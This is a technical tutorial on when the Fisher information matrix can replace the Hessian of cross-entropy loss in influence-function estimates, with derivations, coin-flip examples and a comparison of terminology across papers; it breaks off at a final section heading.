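# Fisher information and the Hessian of cross-entropy loss in influence estimation

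## Influence scores and the matrices they use

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. The technique comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can shift an estimate, and machine-learning researchers now use it to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which involves deleting the example, refitting the model and comparing the results. With a large model and millions of examples, this takes far too much computation. An influence function replaces each refit with a formula that needs only derivatives at the parameters already found.

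The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian matrix of the training loss. In large models the Hessian takes a lot of compute to calculate and may have no inverse, so many authors use another matrix instead. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, a common substitute is the Fisher information matrix. Authors usually justify this by saying that the two matrices are equal at a maximum-likelihood fit. Whether that justification works depends on which matrix an author computed, which is hard to tell because four different matrices have overlapping names.

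### Likelihood, loss and derivatives

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips, and a model gives heads the probability p. The likelihood of p is the probability that the model assigns to the flips as they fell, here p⁷(1 − p)³. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the p that makes this number largest, which is 0.7. Long products are awkward to work with, so statisticians take the logarithm and flip the sign. The result, the negative log-likelihood, is a sum with one term per observation, and it is smallest exactly where the likelihood is largest. In classification, machine-learning authors call the same quantity cross-entropy loss. For a single flip, with y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, the loss is

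ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

A classifier usually computes a logit, θ = log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability p. For example, a logit of 0.847 corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The loss as a function of θ is log(1 + e^θ) − yθ. Its first derivative is p − y and its second derivative is p(1 − p).

The gradient g of an example is the list of first derivatives of its loss, one for each parameter. Statisticians more often use the score, the gradient of the log-likelihood of one observation, which equals −g for these losses. This score is different from an "influence score". The Hessian H is the square matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The coin has one parameter, so g and H are single numbers. At p = 0.7, each head has gradient −0.3 and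 each tail has gradient 0.7. The ten gradients sum to zero, as they must at a minimum, and H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

### Deriving the influence formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. Giving example i, whose loss is ℓᵢ(θ), a small extra weight ε changes the objective to J(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ), whose minimiser is θ(ε). Setting ε = −1/n removes example i from the objective.

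At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every small ε:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε gᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate both sides with respect to ε, then set ε = 0. By the chain rule the first term becomes Hθ′(0). The second term yields gᵢ plus a piece still multiplied by ε, which drops out. So Hθ′(0) + gᵢ = 0, and solving for the rate of change gives

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

Deletion means moving ε by −1/n, so the predicted change in the parameters is +(1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ. One more use of the chain rule carries this over to the loss on a test example t, whose gradient is gₜ:

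change in test loss ≈ (1/n) gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

The influence score is gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, without the factor of 1/n. If it is positive, deleting training example i would raise the test loss. An example's self-influence is its score when it is also the test example, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the same expression with the opposite sign because they report the effect of adding weight. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) scales the extra weight as ε/N, so deletion corresponds to ε = −1. A reader who overlooks these differences can mistake helpful examples for harmful ones.

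For the coin, deleting one tail should raise the logit by (1/10) × 0.7/0.21 = 0.333. Refitting to 7 heads in 9 flips gives a logit of 1.253, a rise of 0.405. The prediction has the right sign but is too small, because deleting a tenth of the data is not an infinitesimal change. The model gives heads a higher probability than tails, and the estimate for them is closer: deleting one head should lower the logit by 0.143, and refitting lowers it by 0.154. The influence score of a tail on the test loss for a new head is −0.3 × 0.7/0.21 = −1. Deleting the tail should therefore lower that loss by 0.1, and refitting lowers it by 0.105.

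Koh and Liang tried leaving out the matrix and just multiplying the two gradients, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of the test image's own digit came out as helpful and every image of the other digit as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many images of the same digit came out as harmful. The inverse Hessian makes the score larger in directions where the rest of the data barely constrain the parameters. It also makes the score independent of the parameters' units. For example, recording the coin's logit in tenths divides each gradient by 10 and H by 100, which leaves the score unchanged.

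The derivation requires the parameters to be at a minimum, the loss to be twice differentiable, and H to be invertible. Koh and Liang ensure invertibility by assuming a strictly convex loss. The derivation does not require the model to be true, because no step depends on where the data came from. If someone had laid ten coins on a table by hand, seven heads up and three tails up, 0.333 would still be the correct first-order prediction of how deleting a tail changes the fit.

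H should be the Hessian of the objective that the fitting procedure minimised, including any penalties. Suppose the coin's loss carries an extra penalty of 0.05θ², which pulls the logit towards zero. The fit moves to a logit of 0.583, or p = 0.642, and the penalty adds 0.1 to the curvature, so H = 0.330. If a tail is deleted and the penalty is kept, the predicted increase in the logit is 0.195, while refitting raises it by 0.214. Using only the likelihood's curvature, 0.230, would give a prediction of 0.279. Koh and Liang include such penalties in the loss, and *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) likewise computes the exact Hessian of the regularised objective.

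### Four matrices

All four matrices are averages over the n training examples. Two of them use outer products. The outer product ggᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the j-th and k-th entries of g. With a single parameter, it is g².

| Matrix | What it averages | Labels | Coin at p = 0.7 | Coin at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian, H | second derivatives of the loss | actual | 0.21 | 0.09 |
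| Fisher, F | outer products of scores | drawn from the model's predictions at the training inputs | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Empirical Fisher, C | outer products of gradients | actual | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Gauss–Newton, G | curvature of the loss in the model's outputs, carried back to the parameters | actual, though for cross-entropy on logits they cancel | 0.21 | 0.09 |

F and C both average squared gradients, but they weight them differently. In the coin example at p = 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.01 for a head and 0.81 for a tail. F weights these by the model's probabilities, so F = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. C weights them by the observed frequencies, seven heads to three tails, so C = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. F and C are equal at the fitted value, p = 0.7, because the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies there.

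The value p = 0.9 does not minimize the loss, but training often stops before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum, the formula still describes the reweighted example's contribution to the next Newton step (a move to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation). At p = 0.9, the contribution of a deleted tail is 1.0 when dividing by H or F, and 0.36 when dividing by C.

The Gauss–Newton matrix comes from splitting the Hessian. A model first turns parameters into outputs f, such as logits, and the loss then compares the outputs with the label. Differentiating this composition twice produces two terms:

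H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₘ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₘ) ∇²fₘ(xᵢ).

Here Jᵢ contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Aᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first sum is G, and the second is the residual term R, which multiplies the prediction errors by the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For the coin, the output is the parameter itself, so its second derivative is zero, which gives R = 0 and G = H.

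R can be nonzero in a slightly larger model, where the logit is the product of two parameters, a × b, as in a tiny two-layer network. The output now has curvature, and each off-diagonal entry of R equals the average prediction error, p − 0.7. These entries are 0.2 at p = 0.9 and zero at the fit. At the fit, however, infinitely many pairs (a, b) have the same product and fit the flips equally well. The loss is flat along this curve of pairs, so H has no inverse and the influence formula is undefined. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) makes this objection to influence functions for deep networks in general. One remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to H before inverting it.

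G also depends on how the computation is divided between model and loss. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) notes that G equals H if the whole model counts as part of the loss. For classifiers, the model conventionally ends at the logits, and the loss converts them to probabilities. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains that G and F coincide for cross-entropy under this split. Recent attribution work such as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) can therefore compute G and interpret it as the Fisher.

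### Who calls what "empirical Fisher"

The term "empirical Fisher" has at least two meanings. The Fisher information of a complete probability model of the data averages over both inputs and labels. The distribution of the inputs is unknown, so in practice one averages over the training inputs instead. Authors close to statistics call the resulting matrix, F, the empirical Fisher, as Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) do in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*. Most machine-learning authors take the use of training inputs for granted and call the matrix "empirical" only if it also uses the training labels, which gives C.

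Kunstner and colleagues draw the line between the two fields roughly there, and they concede that the statistical usage is more accurate. The line is not clean, though. *An efficient Fisher-scoring algorithm for fitting latent class models with individual covariates* (2013), a statistics paper, lists an "empirical information matrix" alongside the expected and observed ones, and this matrix is the outer-product matrix C up to a factor of n. ("Observed information" is the statisticians' name for H.) Delattre and Kuhn (2019), in *Estimating Fisher Information Matrix in Latent Variable Models*, present C as an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information, which is correct under their assumption that the data come from the model at the parameter value where C is computed. Without that assumption, calling C a Fisher information is misleading. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the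 interplay between noise and curvature*, refuse to call it that and give a strong counterexample. If a model fits the mean of a normal distribution and fixes the variance at 1, H and F are 1 for any data, while C at the fit is the variance of the data, and more data will not bring it closer to 1.

C has also been wrongly called "Gauss-Newton". *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attribution method for models of up to 70 billion parameters, writes the "Gauss-Newton" approximation as the product of the matrix of training gradients with its own transpose. This product is n times C. Martens had complained about this mislabelling years earlier.

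| Source | Name for F | Name for C |
|---|---|---|
| Karakida and colleagues | empirical Fisher | — |
| Martens | Fisher | empirical Fisher |
| Kunstner and colleagues | Fisher | empirical Fisher |
| Thomas and colleagues | Fisher | uncentred covariance of the gradients |
| Delattre and Kuhn | Fisher information | estimate of the Fisher information |
| *An efficient Fisher-scoring algorithm for fitting latent class models with individual covariates* | expected information | empirical information |
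| Li and colleagues | — | Gauss–Newton |

Some of these papers sum over examples and others average, so their matrices differ by a factor of n. Without damping, this only rescales every score equally. With damping, the choice matters more, because adding λ to a sum has the same effect as adding λ/n to an average. Two papers that report the same λ may therefore have used very different amounts of damping.

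### How the Fisher entered the formula

The early influence methods had more than one origin, but all of them used the Hessian, H. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) credits influence functions to Frank Hampel's 1974 work and notes that Louis Jaeckel had developed an equivalent method, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. By 1977, Dennis Cook was looking for influential observations in linear regression, and Koh and Liang took the reweighting formula from his 1982 book with Sanford Weisberg. Their own contribution in 2017 was largely to make the formula usable in machine learning, with methods that multiply by the inverse Hessian without forming the matrix explicitly.

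In *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions*, a preprint that became the conference paper *Optimal Subsampling with Influence Functions* (2018), Ting and Brochu (2017) study which rows of a large dataset to keep. When the aim is to recover the parameters, they propose sampling each row with probability proportional to the size of its influence on them. For maximum likelihood, they write that influence as the inverse Fisher information times the score (F⁻¹s in the present notation), on the condition that the model is correctly specified, meaning that some parameter value reproduces the distribution behind the data. However, they suggest estimating the Fisher with the covariance of the scores in the data, so their procedure computes something much closer to C.

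Barshan and colleagues used the Fisher form to explain individual predictions. Ordinary influence scores tend to return the same few outliers for many different inputs. To find training examples that bear on one particular prediction, they divided each score by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. In one version that measure is the square root of the example's self-influence, which they derive with F. Their main text gives gₜᵀF⁻¹gᵢ as the influence score for cross-entropy, citing Ting and Brochu, but omits the condition that the labels follow the model's distribution given the inputs. An appendix includes this condition and shows that the Hessian and Fisher versions agree approximately when it holds. The coin example doesn't need the condition. Its second derivative, p(1 − p), does not contain y, so H and F are equal at every p, regardless of how the flips were generated.

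## When the Hessian of a likelihood loss equals the Fisher information

For most models, unlike the coin, H and F are not exactly equal at every parameter value. The literature contains two arguments for equality. One is a theorem about labels drawn from the model. It holds for nearly any smooth model, but its Hessian is not that of the training loss. The other is an algebraic identity for the training Hessian, which isolates the term that must vanish before F can replace H. An influence calculation needs the identity because deleting an example changes a fit to the actual labels.

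### The information equality

Take one training input and let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to label k. Each pₖ depends on the parameters θ. Let sₖ = ∇log pₖ be the score for label k, a column with one entry per parameter. Whatever the parameters are, the probabilities sum to one:

Σₖ pₖ = 1.

The right-hand side is constant, so the derivative of the left-hand side is zero:

Σₖ ∇pₖ = 0.

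The chain rule gives ∇log pₖ = ∇pₖ/pₖ, so ∇pₖ = pₖsₖ. Substituting this into the sum gives

Σₖ pₖsₖ = 0.

In words, the score has mean zero when the labels come from the model. Now differentiate again. The product rule turns each term into pₖ∇²log pₖ plus sₖ(∇pₖ)ᵀ, and the latter equals pₖsₖsₖᵀ. Therefore

Σₖ pₖ(∇²log pₖ + sₖsₖᵀ) = 0.

The loss on label k is −log pₖ. Moving its second derivatives to the other side leaves

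Σₖ pₖ∇²(−log pₖ) = Σₖ pₖsₖsₖᵀ.

The left-hand side is the expected Hessian of the loss and the right-hand side is the expected outer product of scores. Statisticians call this the information equality. Averaging the right-hand side over the n training inputs gives F.

F can be an average over examples because the score has mean zero. The Fisher information of a whole training set is the expected outer product of the summed scores, which contains a cross-term for every pair of examples. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes in its derivation that these cross-terms disappear. The labels are independent given the inputs, so the expectation of each cross-term is a product of two mean scores, both zero.

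Kunstner and colleagues and Barshan and colleagues prove the equality by a slightly different path. They expand the second derivative of the logarithm for a single label:

∇²(−log pₖ) = sₖsₖᵀ − ∇²pₖ/pₖ.

Weighting by pₖ and summing turns the last term into the second derivative of Σₖ pₖ, which is zero. For a single label, that term is usually nonzero, so the two sides of the information equality differ. For the coin at p = 0.9, neither label's squared score equals the second derivative, which is 0.09. The weighted average of the two squared scores equals it only when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

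Both expectations must therefore use the model's probabilities at the same parameter value as the derivatives. If we instead average the scores at p = 0.9 over the observed flips, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the mean score is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, and the derivation fails at its third line. This happens even when the model is true and however many flips there are, because scores computed at p = 0.9 still average −0.2 over flips from a coin with p = 0.7.

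The training Hessian H averages second derivatives over the actual labels, so the information equality does not involve it. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* describes F as the expected Hessian of the loss under the model's labels and H as the same quantity under the labels in the data, though some of its formulas have a stray minus sign. H therefore equals F exactly when both sets of labels give the same average.

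### Conditions the proof uses

The derivation relies on several regularity conditions:

- The probabilities must sum to one for every parameter value near θ, since the first step differentiates that sum.
- The set of possible labels must not move with the parameters. A uniform distribution between 0 and θ violates this. Its density is 1/θ, so its score is −1/θ at every point, and the mean score cannot be zero.
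- Each log pₖ must have two derivatives in θ, which networks with kinked activation functions lack at some points.
- Differentiating the sum must give the same result as summing the derivatives, at both steps, and the expectations must be finite.

With finitely many labels, the derivative of a sum is always the sum of the derivatives. For continuous labels, the sum becomes an integral, and swapping it with the derivative is valid only under certain conditions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists sufficient conditions for a single parameter. The most restrictive is that the absolute value of the derivative has a finite integral over all labels and any closed interval of parameter values.

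A classifier that ends in a softmax, which turns a list of logits into positive probabilities summing to one, meets every condition for the information equality except possibly smoothness. The equality is therefore rarely in doubt for classifiers. The step from the expected Hessian to H is the one that needs checking.

### The curvature of the loss in the logits

The algebraic argument starts from the earlier split, H = G + R, which follows from the product rule. The chain rule writes the derivative of one example's loss as a sum over the model's outputs:

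∂ℓ/∂θⱼ = Σₘ (∂ℓ/∂fₘ)(∂fₘ/∂θⱼ).

Differentiating the first factor of each term gives the example's part of G, JᵀAJ, and differentiating the second gives its part of R.

For cross-entropy, the matrix A has a simple form. With logits f₁, …, f_K and actual label y, the loss is

ℓ = −f_y + log Σₖ exp(fₖ).

Its first derivative with respect to fₖ is pₖ, minus 1 if k is the actual label. This is the prediction error for class k. The label contributes only a constant to it, so differentiating again removes the label and leaves the derivatives of the softmax: pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere. In matrix form,

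A = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

For three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this is

| | class 1 | class 2 | class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| class 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| class 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

whichever of the three labels the example carries. Each row sums to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For a softmax classifier, F = G at every parameter value and for any data. The score of an example is Jᵀ(e − p), where e is a vector with a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. F averages the outer products of these scores over labels drawn from the model. The Jacobian J does not depend on the label, so this average only involves (e − p)(e − p)ᵀ. Its mean is the covariance matrix of e, diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is the same matrix that appears between Jᵀ and J in G.

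The same holds for any exponential family whose natural parameters are the model's outputs. In such a family the log-probability has the form

log p(y | f) = fᵀT(y) − A(f) + log h(y),

where T(y) is some summary of the label, h does not involve f, and A(f) here is a function that makes the probabilities sum to one. The label multiplies f only linearly, so the second derivatives in f do not contain it. Taking their expectation under the model then changes nothing, and the information equality, applied to the outputs instead of the parameters, gives F = G. Softmax logits are one case. Others are the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, which yields squared error, and the logarithm of a Poisson rate. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, state the condition in its most usable form: F and G coincide if the second derivatives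 of the loss in the outputs are constant in y.

Kunstner and colleagues credit the result to Tom Heskes (2000) for squared error and to Razvan Pascanu and Yoshua Bengio (2014) for cross-entropy. They add that statisticians already knew it from Fisher scoring, a variant of Newton's method that uses F in place of H.

The condition on the outputs is easy to break, for example with a model that predicts both the mean and the log-variance of a normal distribution. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* computes the second derivatives of this model's loss for an observation of 2 when the predicted mean and log-variance are both zero. They form the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), which has a negative eigenvalue. The Fisher information for the same outputs is diagonal, with entries 1 and ½. The usual definition of G does not apply here because it requires a loss that is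 convex in the outputs. One can either convert the two outputs to natural parameters before computing the loss or use F directly.

F = G also limits the rank of F. Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that, in a model with one output, each example adds a matrix of rank at most one to G. F therefore has no inverse when there are more parameters than examples. In principle, R could add curvature to H in the directions where G has none, but Arjevani finds large sets of flat directions even in networks where R is not negligible. Even where H equals F, then, neither matrix is necessarily invertible.

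### Outputs that are linear in the parameters

If every output is a linear function of the parameters, its second derivatives are zero, so R = 0 and H = G. Since F = G, it follows that H = F exactly. Logistic regression and its multi-class version are the standard cases. The equality holds however the labels were assigned, even at random, for any number of labels, and whether or not training has converged.

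Linearity alone gives H = G, but F can still differ from both, as it does in probit regression. Probit regression replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, so its linear output is not a natural parameter. At an output of 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 0.37 if the label is 1 and 0.80 if the label is 0. F weights these values by the model's probabilities, 0.84 and 0.16, which gives 0.44, while H weights them by the label frequencies in the data.

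The linear case also covers some uses of neural networks. If every layer but the last is frozen, the logits are linear in the remaining weights, so H = F for those weights. Barshan and colleagues report in their appendix that the Fisher and the Hessian returned similar examples in practice, but only one of their three models, an image classifier, could have tested the approximation. Another was a logistic regression, and for the third, a recurrent network that classifies surnames by language, they used only the last layer's parameters, so H equals F exactly in both cases.

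For networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as the ReLU (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017) prove in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* that H and G have the same diagonal blocks wherever H exists. Each diagonal block contains the second derivatives within one layer's weights. The blocks between layers can differ because the weights of different layers multiply each other. For example, the coin with logit a × b has no activation function, yet its R is nonzero away from the fit. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* therefore overstates the result when it claims that H and G coincide for these networks wherever H exists.

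### When the outputs curve

When a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters, as in most networks, H = F requires R = 0. Apart from accidental cancellation, R is zero if the prediction errors in it are zero or average to zero at each input.

The classical justification for the Gauss–Newton method in least-squares problems is that the errors are zero. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) studies regression networks that can reproduce their target exactly. At the optimal point, the Hessian reduces to an average of outer products of first derivatives, so it has the same spectrum and rank as the Fisher. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) also treats a squared loss. The Hessian there equals JᵀJ if the fit is perfect, and otherwise includes a correction term that depends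 on the residuals and the second derivatives of the output.

The argument is weaker for cross-entropy. Under squared error, G stays the same size while the errors shrink, so R becomes small by comparison. Under cross-entropy, G contains p(1 − p), which shrinks about as fast as the errors do. For example, in a model with logit θ² and data in which every label is 1, R is 13% of G at θ = 2, where the logit is 4 and the error has magnitude 0.018. At θ = 3, the logit is 9 and the error is nearly 150 times smaller, but R is still 6% of G. Nearly perfect predictions are therefore poor evidence that F⁻¹ is close to H⁻¹. Influence scores depend on the inverse, so their accuracy depends on the relative gap between F and H, which need not be small even when the absolute gap is tiny.

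R is zero even when individual errors are large, as long as the errors average to zero at each input. All examples with the same input share the same second derivatives, so only their mean error contributes to R. If the observed label frequencies at every input match the predicted probabilities, these mean errors are zero, so R = 0 and H = F exactly. This happens with the coin at p = 0.7, where every flip has the same (empty) input.

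Real datasets seldom repeat an input, and a single label cannot match a probability of 0.7. The equality therefore holds only on average over the labels that might have occurred, provided that the model is well specified and the matrices are evaluated at the true parameters. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the version for normally distributed measurement noise, in which the residual term averages to zero when the data come from the model at the parameter being evaluated. In any one sample, R is random and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so H and F agree only approximately.

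### A bound on the gap

Kunstner and colleagues bound the distance between H and G. Let β be a number such that the matrix of second derivatives of every output has no eigenvalue larger than β in absolute value. Then, in averages over examples,

‖H − G‖ ≤ (β/n) Σᵢ Σₘ |∂ℓᵢ/∂fₘ|.

The left-hand side is the spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The right-hand side is β times the average total size of an example's prediction errors. The bound holds because H − G equals R, which is a sum of matrices, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms.

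The proposition as printed squares the norm on the left, but the proof leads to the unsquared form given here. The two sides of the squared version also scale differently with the data. Kunstner and colleagues sum over examples, so entering every example twice would double the right-hand side and quadruple the left. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding inequality for nonlinear least squares, also without squaring the norm.

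The bound sums absolute errors, so it is small only when the errors are small. It stays large for a well-specified model of noisy labels, even though R averages to zero in that case.

### Why a maximum-likelihood fit is not enough

The usual justification for using F is that the model is at a maximum-likelihood fit, where the average gradient is zero. This means that the prediction errors, weighted by the first derivatives of the outputs, sum to zero. R weights the same errors by the second derivatives, so it can be nonzero even at such a fit.

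A model with one parameter can show this. Suppose two inputs, A and B, occur equally often, and the model's logit is θ at A and θ² at B. In the data, the fraction of examples with label 1 is 0.531 at A and 0.831 at B. At θ = 1 both logits are 1, so the model predicts label 1 with probability 0.731 at both inputs, which is 0.2 too high at A and 0.1 too low at B.

| At θ = 1 | Input A | Input B | Average |
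|---|---|---|---|
| First derivative of the logit | 1 | 2 | |
| Second derivative of the logit | 0 | 2 | |
| Mean prediction error | 0.2 | −0.1 | |
| Gradient | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| G, which equals F | 0.197 | 0.786 | 0.492 |
| R | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| H | 0.197 | 0.586 | 0.392 |

The average gradient is zero at θ = 1, so this is a stationary point. It is also the maximum-likelihood fit, because the average loss there is 0.632, compared with 0.662 at the only other local minimum, near θ = −0.91. But H is about 0.39 at θ = 1 and F is about 0.49, so dividing by F instead of H makes every influence score about 20% too small.

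Refitting confirms that H is the right matrix. With 1,000 examples at each input, deleting one example at A with label 1 lowers the fitted θ by 0.00034. The formula predicts 0.00034 with H and 0.00027 with F. Collecting more data at the same label rates would not change either matrix.

Fisher-based scores can also be too large. If the label rates were 0.931 at A and 0.631 at B, θ = 1 would again be a minimum, and F would still be 0.49 because it does not depend on the labels. But R would be +0.1 and H would be 0.59, so the scores would be about 20% too large. If both rates were 0.731, the model would be correct, so the mean error at each input would be zero and H would equal F.

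The bound of Kunstner and colleagues is too loose to be of much use here. At θ = 1, the smallest possible β is 2 and the average absolute error of a single prediction is 0.42, so the bound on the gap is 0.83. The actual gap is 0.1, and F is only 0.49.

With a single parameter, replacing H by F multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of training examples doesn't change. With several parameters, the ranking can change. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 0.39 and 0.49, F is diagonal with both entries equal to 0.49, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Under H, a training example with gradient (0.9, 0) scores 2.3 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 2.0. Under F, the first example scores 1.8 and the second still scores 2.0, so their order reverses.

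### The coin in its probability parameter

For the coin, stationarity does force R to vanish, because there is one parameter and only one input at which errors can occur. Away from the fit, whether H equals F depends on how one writes the parameter. With the logit as the parameter, the two agree everywhere. With the probability p itself as the parameter, the second derivative of the loss is 1/p² for a head and 1/(1 − p)² for a tail. Averaging over seven heads and three tails gives

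H = 0.7/p² + 0.3/(1 − p)².

Weighting by the model's probabilities instead gives

F = 1/p + 1/(1 − p).

| Parameter | H at p = 0.7 | F at p = 0.7 | H at p = 0.9 | F at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Probability | 4.76 | 4.76 | 30.9 | 11.1 |

Both rows use the same model, data and predictions. Converting F from the logit to the probability multiplies it by (dθ/dp)², where dθ/dp is 11.1 at p = 0.9. Converting H also adds a term, the average gradient times the second derivative of θ with respect to p. At p = 0.9 that term is 0.2 × 98.8 = 19.8, which accounts for the whole gap between H and F. At p = 0.7 the average gradient is zero, so the term disappears. In general, changing the parametrisation cannot create or remove a difference between H and F at a stationary point of the likelihood, but it can elsewhere.

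When a model is trained with a penalty, the likelihood's gradient balances the penalty's gradient at the solution, so the likelihood's gradient is not zero there unless the penalty's is too. The penalty 0.05θ² from the earlier example moves the coin's fit to p = 0.642. The likelihood's part of H still equals F at that fit if the parameter is the logit, but if the parameter is the probability, the likelihood's part of H is 4.04 and F is 4.35.

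### A checklist

Before replacing H with F in an influence formula, one can check the following, in this order:

1. The loss is the negative log-probability of a model whose probabilities sum to one, and the regularity conditions hold.
2. F averages over labels drawn from the model, at the same inputs and parameters as H. The training labels give the empirical Fisher C, which has no general reason to equal F.
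3. The model's outputs are natural parameters of an exponential family, such as softmax logits. If so, F = G.
4. The outputs are linear in the parameters that the calculation covers. If so, H = G, and together with item 3 this gives H = F at any parameter value, for any data.
5. If the outputs are not linear, the prediction errors average to zero at each input. A well-specified model with plenty of data achieves this approximately. Very small errors help as well, but under cross-entropy they must be small enough to make R small relative to G.
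6. Any penalty in the training objective contributes its own second derivatives to whichever matrix one inverts.

Convergence to a maximum-likelihood fit makes the Hessian H equal the Fisher information F only in special cases, such as the coin example. Convergence does support the influence formula, which requires a stationary point.

Published explanations sometimes skip the later items. In a summary of work that applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, appliedAI correctly describes the Fisher as using labels predicted by a softmax output. It then states that for cross-entropy the Fisher "is equal to the Hessian of the model's loss over the dataset", and infers that influence scores can be calculated with an approximation of the Fisher that takes little compute. The description satisfies items 1 to 3, which establish that the Fisher equals the Gauss–Newton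 matrix. But a language model's logits are not linear in its weights, and appliedAI does not mention prediction errors, so the step from G to H is unsupported. The sentence would be true if "Gauss–Newton matrix" replaced "Hessian", and the scores would then be influence scores computed with G.

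## What the Cramér–Rao bound says about the inverse Hessian

The inverse Fisher matrix also appears in the Cramér–Rao bound, a theorem about how precisely a model's parameters can be estimated from data. Where H = F, the theorem implies that the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ is large in the directions where the data leave the parameters uncertain. The bound is a lower limit on the variance of an estimator and does not limit how large H⁻¹ can be.

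### The bound and its proof

An estimator is any rule T that turns a dataset into a guess at the parameters. It is unbiased if, for every possible θ, its guesses average to θ over the datasets that the model with parameters θ would produce. Its covariance matrix Cov(T) describes how much the guesses vary from one dataset to the next. For n independent observations from a well-specified model, the bound is

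Cov(T) ⪰ F⁻¹/n,

with F computed at the true parameters. The symbol ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, for every vector u,

Var(uᵀT) ≥ uᵀF⁻¹u/n.

To prove this, let S be the sum of the n scores. Each score has mean zero and the cross-terms between observations vanish, so S has mean zero and covariance nF. Unbiasedness means E[T] = θ. Now differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The derivative of a probability is the probability times its score, so the left side becomes E[TSᵀ], while the right side becomes the identity matrix. Because S has mean zero, E[TSᵀ] is the covariance between T and S, and for any vectors u and v

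Cov(uᵀT, vᵀS) = uᵀv.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a covariance is at most the product of the two variances:

(uᵀv)² ≤ Var(uᵀT) × n vᵀFv.

Choosing v = F⁻¹u makes both uᵀv and vᵀFv equal to uᵀF⁻¹u, and dividing through by this quantity gives the bound. The same argument applies to estimating any smooth quantity ψ(θ), with the gradient of ψ in place of u. The argument requires the regularity conditions of the information equality, and the bound fails for some models that violate them.

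Published versions of the bound differ in small ways that affect calculations. The lecture notes *IEMS 402 Note lec6* include the factor 1/n. *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (Sourati, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2016) defines the Fisher information for one observation but omits the 1/n, and has a stray minus sign in front of the bound.

If the coin's parameter is the probability of heads p, the share of heads in n flips attains the bound. It is unbiased, and its variance p(1 − p)/n equals 1/(nF), since F is 1/(p(1 − p)). If the parameter is the logit, no unbiased estimator exists. The expected value of any estimator based on n flips is a polynomial in p, which stays finite as p approaches 1, while the logit grows without limit. Classifiers work in logits, so the large-sample result is the useful one for them.

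### What a maximum-likelihood fit achieves

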